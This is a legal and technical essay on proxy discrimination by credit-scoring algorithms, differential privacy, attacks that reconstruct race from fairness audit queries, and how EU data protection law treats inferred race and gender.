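Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argued in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that European lawyers had been too quick to treat biased algorithms as indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination does not require intent, so it can result from using a model. Their later paper with Hilde Weerts focuses on what they call inherent direct discrimination, which happens when a decision relies on a feature "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute.

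A claimant would have to show both that the feature can reveal the attribute (proxy capacity) and that the model uses it against her (proxy use). The feature must have significantly influenced her score, but it need not be the main cause. If she proves both, the company generally cannot defend itself by citing the model's accuracy.

Weerts and colleagues give examples of features that a model could plausibly pick up. In a country where same-sex couples cannot marry, a credit model that favours married applicants discriminates directly against gay applicants. Location data precise to the nearest metre can separate people who use the women's toilets from those who use the men's, or show who visits a place of worship. An advertising system trained to get clicks would use such differences if they helped it get more clicks.

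The main objection is that most proxies are imperfect, and the rules on indirect discrimination exist to deal with imperfect correlation. At Lender A, for example, working hours predict repayment because they affect income. If a statistical link were enough for direct discrimination, Lender A would lose without being able to offer that explanation. Employers could hardly consider pay, experience or occupation either, since all of them correlate with sex.

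Weerts and colleagues largely accept this objection. They conclude from the case law that direct discrimination seems to require a deterministic link, while features with a statistical link belong under indirect discrimination. They explain the deterministic link by asking, as in *James*, whether the feature would apply to this person but for her sex. That question needs careful limits, because many women could truthfully say that they would work full time but for expectations about who looks after children, yet courts have dealt with part-time work under indirect discrimination since *Jenkins*.

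But a strict requirement of a deterministic link doesn't explain every case. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that *WABE* went beyond exact correspondence. They also set aside what they call subjective discrimination, in which the attribute influences a decision-maker's thinking, perhaps unconsciously. *CHEZ* is closer to that type. *Slagelse*, decided after their paper appeared, suggests that evidence about why someone adopted a criterion can make up for an inexact correspondence between the criterion and the protected attribute. Courts have no established way to look for such reasons in a trained model.

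### A model that guesses gender from hours

The percentages in this table come from the earlier calculations for American workers, and the figure for the combined features assumes that those features are independent.

| What lowers the applicant's score | Whom it affects | Probable type of discrimination | Can the lender justify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working under 30 hours | About 65% women | Indirect | Yes, if it can show a real need |
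| Short hours, an office job and a degree together | About 86% women | Indirect | Yes, on the same condition |
| Being listed as a "wife" | Almost only women | Direct | No |
| A separate estimate that the applicant is a woman | Everyone whom the lender takes to be a woman | Direct | No |

Using a combination of features can still be direct discrimination if everyone who matches it is a woman for a reason that will hold outside the data, as with people who attended a girls' school. Weerts and colleagues warn that searching through many combinations is likely to find some links that exist only by chance.

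An explicit gender estimate is different because the lender acts on sex itself, however weak the evidence. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a similar British case from the 1980s, in which a medical school wrote a program to sort applications based on past admissions decisions. The program reproduced the selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background. The school, St George's in London, used names and places of birth to classify applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian", and an applicant could lose 15 points for a non-European name. The Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced the law at the time, found the school guilty of discrimination. British law also protects people who are wrongly believed to have a protected attribute, so a man penalised as a probable woman has a better claim there than in the United States.

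Lender B never estimates anyone's gender, but its model marks down short hours only because more women work them. A claimant could argue, by analogy with *CHEZ*, that sex is the real reason for the lower score. But in *CHEZ* the electricity company's staff had expressed a view about Roma, whereas nobody at Lender B has expressed one about women. Under existing case law, a court would more likely treat this as indirect discrimination.

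Even so, Lender B faces much more legal risk than it would in the United States. *Bilka* requires a justification unrelated to sex, and the hours column is useful to Lender B only because it correlates with sex. The European Commission made a similar distinction in its guidelines on *Test-Achats*. Under the guidelines, insurers may use features that correlate with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right". The Commission's example was engine size, which insurers may use to price car insurance even though men tend to drive more powerful cars.

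Lender A can explain why hours matter, but it must also show that it needs them. If its files already record income, and hours add almost nothing once the model accounts for income, a court could find using hours unnecessary.

An applicant cannot retrain either lender's model to find out what role hours play in it, but *Danfoss* (1989) offers some help. A Danish company paid individual supplements under a system that its employees could not understand, and women earned less than men on average. The Court of Justice held that when pay is this opaque and women earn less on average across a sufficiently large group of employees, the employer must prove that it does not discriminate. The same reasoning could apply to a lender that cannot explain how its model reaches a score, though applicants would still need evidence of a gap between women and men.

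European law also gives Lender B less reason than American law does to avoid checking its model, because a European lender can be liable whether or not it knows that hours are a proxy for gender.

### Deliveroo and the Dutch student grants

On 31 December 2020, an Italian court applied indirect discrimination law to an algorithm that scored working patterns. Three trade unions had sued the food delivery company Deliveroo in Bologna. Every Monday, riders booked the coming week's shifts through an app. Those with the best scores could book at 11 a.m., while others had to wait until 3 p.m. or 5 p.m., when fewer shifts were left. The score depended on how often riders worked the busiest evening shifts and whether they turned up for shifts they had booked. Cancelling less than 24 hours ahead lowered the score, whatever the reason.

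The court found that this put riders who went on strike at a particular disadvantage, and the law protected them because it treated union activity as a form of belief. The judge observed that riders who were ill or caring for a child would be disadvantaged in the same way. Deliveroo's system did not register why a rider had cancelled, but the company did make corrections when a rider had an accident on a delivery or the app failed. The judge therefore considered that Deliveroo had chosen to ignore other reasons. Deliveroo had not explained exactly how it calculated the scores or provided a sufficient justification. The court awarded the unions €50,000, although Deliveroo had already stopped using the system.

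The unions won without showing that the software inferred anything about anyone, and without presenting detailed statistics. A gender discrimination claim would usually need statistics, unless the disadvantage was as obvious as it was for strikers. The ruling came from a court of first instance, so other judges need not follow it.

A Dutch case involved more typical proxies. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, gave more money to students who lived away from their parents and used a risk score to decide whose living arrangements to check. The score used age, type of education and the distance between the student's and parents' addresses. It did not include ethnic origin, but DUO checked students with a migration background disproportionately often. The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024 and later that year set aside €61 million to repay students. DUO had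 a legitimate aim, since some students did claim the higher grant while living at home. But it had chosen its criteria largely from staff experience and had not properly tested whether they worked, so it could offer little justification for them.

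## Is a correct statistical guess a privacy violation in the way an audit leak is?

A lender can learn an applicant's gender from an audit leak or from a correct guess, but differential privacy, the standard technical definition of privacy, counts only the leak as a violation. The leak reveals what her own record says, whereas the lender could make the guess from a pattern in other people's data even if her record had no gender entry. Critics answer that she loses the same secret either way. They are right that the definition doesn't protect her from the guess, but what the lender may do with a guess is a separate question from how much it has learned.

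### How one answer gives an applicant away

Developers who cannot see race or gender can check a model for bias by sending the compliance team an audit query for the model's statistical parity gap. This gap is the rate of favourable decisions in one group minus the rate in the other.

Suppose the test file holds ten applicants, eight in the first group and two in the second. The developers submit a model that accepts only one of them, Anna. If Anna is in the first group, its acceptance rate is 1/8 and the other group's is zero, so the answer is +1/8. If she is in the second group, the answer is −1/2. Either answer reveals her group and how many people are in it.

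A model that accepts only one person would look odd, so Hamman and colleagues also show how to do this with two ordinary models. Suppose the first model accepts four of the eight people in the first group and one of the two in the second, so the gap is zero. The second model makes the same decisions, except that it also accepts Anna, whom the first refused. The gap is now 5/8 − 1/2 = +1/8 if she is in the first group, and 4/8 − 2/2 = −1/2 if she is in the second. The two models are almost equally accurate, and neither query looks suspicious on its own.

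The developers can then recover everyone's group. Each accepted applicant adds 1/8 to the gap or subtracts 1/2 from it, depending on their group, so every answer gives an equation with ten unknowns, one per applicant. Ten models give ten equations, which the developers can solve if no equation follows from the others. Nine models are enough, because the group sizes provide the tenth equation.

If one group is small, they need far fewer queries than there are people. They can use a method called compressed sensing, which starts by assuming everyone is in the larger group, then looks for the smallest set of exceptions that explains the answers. For n people with N₀ in the smaller group, the number of queries needed grows roughly in proportion to N₀ × log(n ÷ N₀).

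Hamman and colleagues tried this on the Adult census records, with race as the hidden attribute. They kept only Black and white people, of whom 10.4% were Black. They made each new model by randomly moving every score from a base model up or down by at most 0.1. The models still averaged 86% accuracy. For a test file of 100 people, 25 queries recovered race with 63% accuracy, averaged over the two groups, where guessing would score 50%, and 40 queries recovered it for everyone. For 1,000 people, 300 queries gave 79% accuracy and 400 recovered race for everyone.

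This attack doesn't rely on a correlation between race and anything else in the file. If someone shuffled the race entries at random, so that jobs and addresses no longer predicted them, the attack should still recover every entry, while a guess from the other columns would do no better than chance.

### Adding noise to the answers

The compliance team can defend itself by adding random noise to its answers. Differential privacy specifies how much noise is enough. In the version that Hamman and colleagues use, any given answer must be almost as likely whichever race the file records for one applicant, with everyone else's entry unchanged:

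P(answer | her entry says Black) ≤ e^ε × P(answer | her entry says white)

The same must hold with the two races swapped. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets how strict the guarantee is, and e is about 2.718. The ratio of the two probabilities is a Bayes factor. ε therefore limits how strongly the answers can count as evidence about her race, provided that the developers' beliefs about other applicants don't depend on her race. If ε is 0, the answers reveal nothing about her race. If ε is 1, they can multiply the odds by at most 2.7. For comparison, working under 30 hours a week multiplies the odds that someone is a woman by 1.95, which corresponds to an ε of 0.67.

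The Laplace method, the standard way to meet the guarantee, bases the amount of noise on the largest change one entry could make in any possible file. The worst case is a file with only two Black applicants, where changing one entry can move the gap by about 50 percentage points. In a file with 104 Black applicants out of 1,000, changing one entry moves it by about one percentage point at most. Hamman and colleagues' method, Attribute-Conceal, bases the amount of noise mainly on the team's actual file. It includes a correction so that the amount of noise doesn't reveal the entries.

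These are their results for 40 queries about 100 people. A gap can range from −1 to 1.

| Privacy parameter | Largest Bayes factor allowed | Average error: Attribute-Conceal | Average error: Laplace | Race recovered: Attribute-Conceal | Race recovered: Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 0.078 | 0.660 | 55% | 57% |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 0.012 | 0.237 | 49% | 43% |
| 100 | about 10⁴³ | 0.0007 | 0.028 | 67% | 47% |
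| No noise | No limit | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

At a parameter of 100, Attribute-Conceal's answers are almost exact, but its guarantee offers very little protection. It allows an answer to be about 10⁴³ times more likely if the applicant is Black than if she is white. This one attack recovered race less often than it had without noise, but a guarantee should also cover attacks that nobody has tried yet. Attribute-Conceal also leaked more than the Laplace method at this setting, 67% against 47%, so some of its accuracy came from giving applicants less privacy. Even a parameter of 5 gives a weak guarantee, since it allows a Bayes factor of 148, which can raise a 10% chance that someone is Black to 94%.

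The smallest reported errors are also hard to reconcile with the published formulas. For the table's third row, the formulas imply that half of the noise values should exceed about 0.27 under Attribute-Conceal and 0.14 under the Laplace method. With 1,000 people and 400 queries, those thresholds are about 0.26 and 1.4. The new method should therefore help with larger files, but by less than the experiments suggest.

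It looks much more useful if the team limits the number of queries, because each additional query requires more noise. For one query about a file of 1,000 people, 104 of them Black, the formulas give typical noise of about 6 percentage points at a parameter of 1, compared with 35 under the Laplace method. That much noise would hide a small gap but not a large one, and the guarantee is meaningful at that setting.

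### The same test applied to a guess

A guess from working hours passes this test. If someone changed an applicant's gender entry from female to male, the lender's estimate from her 25-hour week would stay at 65%. The guess therefore reveals nothing about the entry in the sense that differential privacy measures, and this would hold even if such guesses were always right.

The applicant may have been one of the workers whose data went into the national figures, but those figures describe 144 million people, and the pattern would look the same without her. Differential privacy limits what others can learn about people from their participation in a dataset. It is not meant to prevent conclusions that others could have drawn without their data.

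High accuracy can still be a warning sign. In *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, Dwork, Smith and colleagues describe an attacker who can correctly guess the sickle cell status of 99.999% of the people in a database. They say most people would agree that this violates any reasonable idea of privacy. But they mean an attack that works on arbitrary datasets, including ones where nothing else in the data is connected with the disease. The audit attack is of this kind, but the working-hours guess fails when men and women work the same hours.

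### The census dispute

Researchers argued over this distinction in 2021, when the US Census Bureau was preparing to add noise to the 2020 figures under differential privacy. In April it released a trial version, made by adding noise to the 2010 census. Researchers at Harvard tested how the noise would affect the drawing of voting districts and whether it would prevent anyone from predicting voters' race.

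Adding noise to census data barely changed how accurately BISG, which predicts race from surname and address, classified 5.8 million North Carolina voters. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) reported this test in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*. With the original 2010 figures and surnames alone, BISG misclassified 15.1% of the voters. The error rate was also 15.1% with noise at a privacy parameter of 12.2, and 15.6% at the stricter setting of 4.5. Adding first and middle names cut the error to about 10% with all three sets of figures. In the paper's first draft, they concluded that the new disclosure avoidance system might not protect privacy universally.

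Ten specialists replied within weeks, among them Cynthia Dwork, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith, who had helped introduce differential privacy in 2006. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021), they compare race prediction with medical research. Studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who hears that a Mr S smokes can conclude that his risk is higher, even though the studies were done before he was born. If that conclusion violated his privacy, they write, we would have to "define science to be a privacy attack".

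In their comparison, a voter's name and address correspond to smoking, and race corresponds to cancer. The prediction may change if the voter moves across the country, though the voter's race does not. They take this as proof that the prediction describes a relationship between names, places and race, and doesn't disclose anyone's census answer. In their view, Kenny's group had shown that the new system worked, because the noise hid individual answers and left the statistical pattern intact.

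*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* provides a useful baseline, which is to guess that each person belongs to the majority race of their census block. This guess is right about 75% of the time. The paper calls it a "simple inference non-attack" because the Census Bureau intends people to be able to learn a block's majority race. A claimed attack on census data should therefore have to be more accurate than this guess before anyone counts it as a leak.

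By August, Kenny and colleagues had revised their paper and accepted that an accurate prediction need not violate differential privacy, but they kept a more practical objection. Race is perhaps the most sensitive thing the census asks about, and the Bureau had adopted the new system partly because an experiment with the old data had revealed the race of 17% of respondents. Kenny and colleagues argue that if a stranger with a voter list can predict race as well as before, the public should consider that when deciding how much accuracy to give up.

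Bun and colleagues are right that the Bureau owes census respondents the confidentiality it promised, and that BISG does not expose their answers. But the title of their reply is broader than their argument supports. A voter whose race someone predicts may never have filled in a census form, and she may object to the use of her name and address, which the Bureau's promise doesn't cover. Similarly, in the smoking example, no study wronged Mr S, but an insurer that obtained records of his cigarette purchases to estimate his cancer risk might have wronged him.

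The dispute also gives a sense of scale for the audit defence. The Bureau raised its parameter from 12.2 to a final value of 19.61, which Kenny and colleagues calculate made the guarantee more than 1,000 times looser. A parameter of 100 makes it about 10³⁵ times looser still.

### Counting every gain in knowledge

Other researchers define a loss of privacy by what an observer ends up knowing. In *Privacy Against Statistical Inference*, du Pin Calmon and Fawaz (2012) imagine that Alice wants to send Bob some data in return for a service, such as recommendations. Bob provides the service honestly but is curious about something else that correlates with the data. He knows the correlation in advance. The privacy loss is the amount by which Alice's message reduces his uncertainty:

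I(S; U) = H(S) − H(S | U)

Here S is the secret, U is what Bob receives, and H is uncertainty measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin, and also, very nearly, the uncertainty about the gender of a worker picked at random. The national figures on working hours and occupation give these results:

| What the lender learns | Chance that the applicant is a woman | Uncertainty removed |
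|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 0 |
| Works under 30 hours | 65% | 0.06 bits |
| Works 60 hours or more | 28% | 0.14 bits |
| Short hours, an office job and a degree (if independent) | 86% | 0.41 bits |
| A noiseless audit answer about her | 0% or 100% | 1 bit |

On this measure, the guess and the leak differ only in degree. Knowing only someone's approximate working hours removes an average of about 0.02 bits of uncertainty across all workers, a fiftieth of what the audit answer removes. This gap shrinks as the lender adds columns of data, but differential privacy would not measure that change.

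The case for measuring privacy this way is strongest when people's secrets are linked. Imagine a firm with ten offices of 100 people each, where whole offices joined a union in a known order. Someone publishes the number of members with noise that satisfies differential privacy at a strict parameter of 0.1. The true number must be a multiple of 100, so an observer who rounds the published figure to the nearest hundred will get it right more than 99% of the time. The observer can then work out which offices joined, and therefore whether each employee is a member. This is a simple version of du Pin Calmon and Fawaz's proof that a differentially private release can leak any amount of information, however small the parameter.

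A defender of differential privacy would correctly say that no employee's own record gave her away, because her colleagues' records were enough, but this won't comfort an employee who wanted to keep her membership secret. The same problem can arise in an audit. If an observer knows that four members of a family always have the same race, all four entries give evidence about each member, and the cap on the Bayes factor rises from e^ε to e^(4ε).

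They acknowledge that their approach has a practical weakness. Their measure depends on what the observer already knows, while differential privacy needs no assumption about that. An observer who has met Alice learns nothing about her gender from her hours, and one who knows her occupation learns less than a stranger would. A compliance team therefore has to choose an observer before it can calculate the loss.

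Critics also say that the comparison classifies too many releases as privacy violations. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that if any difference between knowledge before and after a release counts as a loss, then a study showing that smoking causes cancer violates the privacy of every smoker. This objection is convincing when the release is a table about a population, but less so when it is Alice's own file, because Bob already knows how hours relate to gender and learns from the file that Alice works 25 hours. The comparison is therefore a reasonable way to measure what an applicant reveals by stating her hours, but a poor way to measure her privacy loss from a labour survey.

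A more recent proposal, *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2024), measures only how much a release reveals about one specified secret beyond what the observer already knew. This suits discrimination law, which names the attributes that matter. The paper also analyses quantization, which replaces exact values with coarser ones. A lender could quantize working hours by recording only whether an applicant works full time, but it would lose some information about income.

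None of these measures depends on why Bob wanted to know. A compliance officer who estimates gender to look for bias removes as many bits of uncertainty as a manager who estimates it to turn women away.

### When is an inference reasonable?

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt define the purpose of privacy broadly, as protecting a person's identity, reputation and control over how others see her. On that view, it matters little whether a lender read her gender in a file or worked it out from other data. They object that the law focuses on the data a company collects, although the harm comes from what the company infers from the data and how it uses those inferences.

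They propose a new right against what they call high-risk inferences. These are inferences that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, or that nobody can easily verify but that a company uses for important decisions. Before using such inferences on a large scale, the company would have to explain:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose;
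- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

If the lender used its guess about gender to decide on loans, the guess would fail on every count. The applicant gave her hours as evidence of income, the law forbids the lender to count her gender against her, and a guess based on hours alone is right about 58% of the time. An estimate made only to check for bias does much better, because it serves a good purpose and only has to be reliable for groups. It might still fail if the team used only hours, which predict gender so weakly that most gaps between groups would be very hard to measure.

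The right would also cover some models that never produce an explicit guess. Wachter and Mittelstadt want companies to disclose how far their inferences rely on proxies for sensitive attributes. Lender B, whose model uses hours only because they stand in for gender, would have to discover and report that reliance. Wachter and Mittelstadt cite as precedent a German credit-scoring law, since replaced, that barred scores based solely on a person's address and required lenders to tell people when a score used their address.

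The second half of the proposal, a right to contest an inference afterwards, works less well for gender. If the lender takes a man for a woman, he can correct the mistake only by disclosing his gender, which he may have wanted to keep private. A woman whose gender the lender guessed correctly would have to argue that the lender should not have guessed at all. Wachter and Mittelstadt allow that kind of challenge, but they don't intend it to take decisions away from companies, so the lender could listen to her and change nothing.

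"Reasonable" is also much harder to check than a privacy parameter. Mathematicians should agree about whether a method satisfies differential privacy, but two regulators could disagree about whether hours are an acceptable basis for estimating someone's gender. Still, the proposal is the only one of these approaches that separates the bias check from the discriminatory loan decision, which is probably the distinction that matters most to an applicant.

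### Combining audit answers with a guess

Developers can use both leaks and inference. A compliance team might try to reveal less by reporting only the size of the gap between groups, not which group does better. Hamman and colleagues prove that developers can still sort everyone into two groups with as many queries as there are people, though they can't tell which group is which.

Working hours predict one person's gender barely better than chance, but they can help identify the gender of a whole group. Suppose developers have separated 500 women from 500 men, all with typical American working hours, but don't know which group is which. About 78 of the women and 40 of the men should work under 30 hours a week. Chance would rarely reverse a difference that large, so the developers can safely label the group with more short-hours workers as women, which gives them the gender of all 1,000 people.

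Conversely, a fact about fairness can improve a guess about individuals. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction*, studied an outsider who wants to recover the protected attributes of the people whose records were used to train a model. The outsider knows everything else in those records, the model's decisions about the same people, and that the model treats the groups about equally. Unlike the developers in the audit attack, this outsider needs only that one fact about fairness.

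Suppose a model approves 50 of 100 applicants, and an outsider knows that it approves women and men at the same rate. The outsider first labels 40 people as women, 10 of them approved, and 60 as men, 40 of them approved. Those approval rates are 25% and 67%, so some labels must be wrong. The outsider then relabels ten approved "men" as women and ten refused "women" as men, choosing the people whose labels were least certain. Both rates are now 50%, but the new labels could still be wrong.

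In the experiments, the outsider also had a separate sample from the same population that included people's attributes, and used it to train the model that made the first guess. The results below are averages over 100 runs, for models adjusted to give equal rates of favourable decisions. In the last column, the outsider had to estimate which fairness rule the adjusted model followed and how closely.

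| Records and hidden attribute | First guess correct | Correct after adjustment | Correct with the rule estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: gender | 80.8% | 85.1% | 84.8% |
| Texas health coverage: youngest quarter or older | 86.1% | 87.4% | 87.3% |
| Texas incomes: white or not | 69.0% | 75.6% | 74.3% |

The fairness information helped most with race in the Texas income records, where the first guess was weakest. These models used separate cut-offs for each group, so their decisions already depended directly on the attribute. But Ferry and colleagues found similar gains, up to about six percentage points, with a method that uses the attribute only in training. The gain was larger when the model came closer to equal treatment. It almost disappeared when the fairness rule equalised decisions only among people with a good outcome, such as a high income, because that rule did not constrain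 decisions about everyone else.

Keeping the fairness rule secret gave little protection, as the last column shows. Ferry and colleagues argue that differential privacy would not help much either, because correcting the guesses relies on a fact about whole groups. An exact guarantee of equal rates does violate differential privacy, since changing one person's entry could make the guarantee false. But an approximate statement can satisfy differential privacy and still be accurate enough to correct many guesses.

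The improved guess therefore falls between an inference and a leak. It depends on the recorded attributes, because someone had to use them to make the model fair, but it would be much the same without any one person's entry. By the reasoning of Bun and colleagues, that makes it statistical inference, even though it concerns the people whose records trained the model. By du Pin Calmon and Fawaz's measure, it is a further privacy loss beyond what the other columns already revealed.

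Few outsiders would have everything this method requires, but a lender's own developers already have the applicants' files and the model's decisions. They could get a sample that includes gender or race from public census records. They would then only need to know that the model had passed its fairness check, which the compliance team has good reason to tell them.

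## Does European privacy law protect a race or gender that was inferred?

European privacy law protects an inferred race much more strictly than an inferred gender. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, treats a guess about a particular person as that person's data, even if the guess is wrong. It also largely bans the use of certain sensitive data, which includes racial or ethnic origin but not sex. A lender therefore needs one of a few narrow exceptions to estimate an applicant's race from her surname and address. It needs only an ordinary legal basis to estimate her gender from her working hours, though it may struggle to find one.

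### A guess is personal data

The GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person. In Nowak (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland asked to see his script from an exam he had failed. The Court of Justice held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data, because the term includes opinions and assessments that relate to someone through their content, purpose or effect. A note in a lender's file that an applicant is 65% likely to be a woman relates to the applicant through its content, and also through its purpose if the lender made it to assess them.

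An inferred race or gender can be personal data even if it is wrong. In a 2007 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities said that information need not be "true or proven" to be personal data. They pointed out that the law already provides for incorrect information by giving people a right to challenge it.

Austria's postal company used social and demographic criteria to estimate which political parties people were likely to support, then used the estimates to sell addresses to advertisers. One man, whom the company had linked to a party without his consent, sued for €1,000. Austrian courts treated such estimates as personal data about political opinions, although the company had only applied statistics about groups to individuals. BISG also applies group statistics to individuals, using surnames and addresses to estimate race. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that the man could not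 get compensation for the breach alone. He had to show that it had harmed him, but the harm did not have to be serious.

The GDPR applies to what Lender B does with the applicant's hours and her score, because both are personal data. It applies even though the lender's model, which uses hours only because they are a proxy for gender, never records an inferred gender. A table showing how many women work short hours is not personal data, because it isn't about anyone in particular.

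### Sex is missing from the list

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special category data unless an exception applies. These are data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, together with genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. The exceptions include explicit consent and laws that serve a substantial public interest, but not a company's own legitimate interests. A lender that wanted to estimate race would usually have to ask applicants for consent, and they must be able to refuse without losing the loan.

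Sex was also absent from the list in the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention, on which later European laws built. One practical reason may be that first names and titles reveal most people's sex, so restricting data that reveals it would affect almost every customer record.

The lender can rely on its legitimate interests under Article 6 to use an inferred gender if it needs the information for a lawful purpose and the applicant's interests do not outweigh its own. The Court of Justice applied this test to gender in January 2025. SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets, required online customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". The Court held that the company did not need their titles to sell a ticket, since it could greet everyone neutrally. It also told the French court to consider the risk of discrimination based on gender identity.

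If a railway can't require customers to give their title so that it can address them politely in emails, a lender will find it hard to justify estimating customers' gender without telling them. It can't justify doing so to offer women worse terms, because discrimination law forbids that. It has a much better case for estimating gender to check its model for bias.

### What the Court says data can reveal

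The Court of Justice has interpreted Article 9 broadly. A Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded environmental body to declare his private interests, including his partner's name, for publication online. In C-184/20 (2022), the Court held that publishing the name would involve special category data because readers could work out his sexual orientation from it by an "intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction", even though the name is not sensitive in itself.

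Deducing sexual orientation from a couple's first names normally starts with a guess about gender. A reader concludes that both names belong to men, for example, and infers their sexual orientation from that. Article 9 does not restrict a guess about gender on its own, but it may apply when someone uses the guess to work out sexual orientation.

In C-252/21 (2023), Germany's competition authority had objected to how Meta linked Facebook accounts to people's activity on other websites. Visits to some of those sites, such as gay dating services, could reveal sensitive facts about the visitors. The Court said that Article 9 applies if the data can reveal such facts, regardless of whether the information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it.

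C-21/23 (2024) concerned a German pharmacist who sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. Customers gave their names and delivery addresses, and some were presumably buying for relatives. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought the orders revealed too little about any customer's health to count as health data. The Court disagreed and held that they were health data because the medicines were probably, though not certainly, for the customers.

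The Court has not set a minimum probability that an inference must reach before the underlying data count as sensitive. If any increase in the likelihood of a sensitive fact were enough, nearly every surname and address would be special category data, and a shop would need explicit consent to keep a list of customers. The Court has not said that any increase is enough, and the link in each of these cases was closer than the link between most surnames and race.

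### Holding a surname or drawing a conclusion from it

Regulators have avoided that result by looking at what an organisation does with the data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in guidelines on social media advertising that Article 9 does not automatically apply when a platform holds data from which someone could infer sensitive facts. The platform must not draw the inference and must take steps to prevent it. But once the platform puts someone into a religious or political category, Article 9 applies even if the category is wrong.

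Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says that a company doesn't need an Article 9 exception just to keep surnames in a customer database, even though many surnames suggest an ethnicity or religion. The company does need one if it uses the surnames to send advertising to people of a particular ethnicity. The regulator considers how certain the inference is and whether the organisation is making it deliberately. An "educated guess" falls outside Article 9 unless the organisation intends to treat someone differently because of it.

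The GDPR's introductory text supports a distinction between holding data that could reveal a trait and inferring the trait from it. It says that photographs should not always count as special category data, although most photographs of people show their skin colour.

The British test is harder to reconcile with the pharmacy judgment, which does not bind British courts. In Britain, a compliance team that uses BISG only to look for gaps between groups might argue that it is making educated guesses and treating nobody differently. In the EU, it is safer to assume that any deliberate estimate of an individual's race is special category data, even if the estimate is unreliable.

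Nobody has settled how privacy law treats a model that relies on postcodes because they stand in for race but never estimates anyone's race. The *Meta* judgment helps the applicant, because under it the lender need not have meant to learn her race. Under the regulators' approach, the lender can reply that it inferred nothing. The legal status of an implicit inference is therefore uncertain in privacy law for much the same reason as in discrimination law.

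### What a person can do about the guess

A person has the right to see the data that a company holds about her, including its guesses. She can also ask how an automated decision used her data. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of which data the check used and how. A formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help.

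An applicant to Lender B might learn in this way that her score would rise if she worked longer hours, but not that hours matter only because they indicate gender. The lender may not know this either.

The right to correction works poorly for probabilities. The EU's regulators give the example of a medical computer system that places a patient in a group with a high risk of heart disease. If he never becomes ill, the classification is not necessarily inaccurate, because it only means that he was more likely to. He can still add a statement of his own. Similarly, "65% likely to be a woman" can be correct about people who work 25 hours a week even when the applicant is a man. If the file simply lists him as "female", the lender must correct it. In *Deldits* (2025), the Court required Hungary to correct its record of a transgender refugee's gender and said Hungary could not demand proof of surgery.

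When a lender relies on its legitimate interests, the applicant can also object to the guess, but only if she knows about it. If she objects, the lender must stop using the guess unless it has compelling reasons to continue, and it must always stop using it for direct marketing.

Article 22 restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone, such as refusing credit. A company may use such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human review the decision. Companies can't avoid the rule by buying a score, because the Court held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A lender may still fall outside the rule if an employee makes the final decision. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that people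 may "rubber stamp" a computer's recommendation because they lack the time or context to assess it.

Race also gets additional protection from automated decisions. These may use special category data, which includes race but not sex, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the general restrictions on automated decisions but kept strict ones for decisions based on special category data, so the exclusion of sex matters more in Britain than it did before.

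### Laws that ban the inference itself

Two newer EU laws prohibit certain guesses outright. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race and several other attributes. Biometric data are measurements of the body or behaviour, such as face shape or voice. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover for selling or using software that deduces job applicants' race from their video interviews. The ban doesn't cover guesses based on surnames, addresses or working hours, or guesses about sex based on a face.

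The Platform Work Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) covers many more kinds of data, but it applies only to companies that organise work through apps and websites, such as delivery services. Article 7(1)(e) forbids these companies to process "any personal data to infer" the attributes in the first nine rows of this table, which reproduce the directive's list. The list does not include sex.

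| Attribute | Special category data under the GDPR? | On the AI Act's list for biometric data? | On the directive's list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Race | Yes |
| Migration status | No | No | Yes |
| Political opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religious or philosophical beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | Yes, as health data | No | Yes |
| State of health, including chronic disease or HIV status | Yes | No | Yes |
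| Emotional or psychological state | Only if it concerns health | No, though a separate ban covers reading emotions at work | Yes |
| Trade union membership | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex life or sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | No | No | No |

Suppose a delivery app records when each rider is available. A rider who logs off every Friday at midday may be Muslim, and one whose hours suddenly drop may be ill. The app may keep these records, but its monitoring and decision-making systems may not use them to infer religion or health. Article 7 also forbids using data to predict whether riders will exercise rights such as joining a union or taking collective action. The app may not collect any data about a rider while the rider is neither working nor offering to work.

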